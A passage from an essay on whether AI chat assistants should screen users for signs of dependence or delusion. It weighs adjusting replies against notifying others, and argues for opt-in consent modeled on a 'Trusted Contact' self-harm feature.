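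Some of this disagreement is about facts. A trial showing that a mild response helps flagged users would strengthen the case for screening, and evidence that people stop confiding in a monitored assistant would weaken it. Until such evidence exists, the case for changing replies is much stronger than the case for contacting anyone about a user's apparent dependence or delusions. The disagreement about consent would remain, but companies could avoid much of it by asking users for permission in advance, as Trusted Contact already does for self-harm. A similar option could let users choose, while they are well, whether software should look for signs of dependence or delusion and whom it should tell. NPR had trouble finding Trusted Contact, and few people would benefit from a new option that was equally hard to find.
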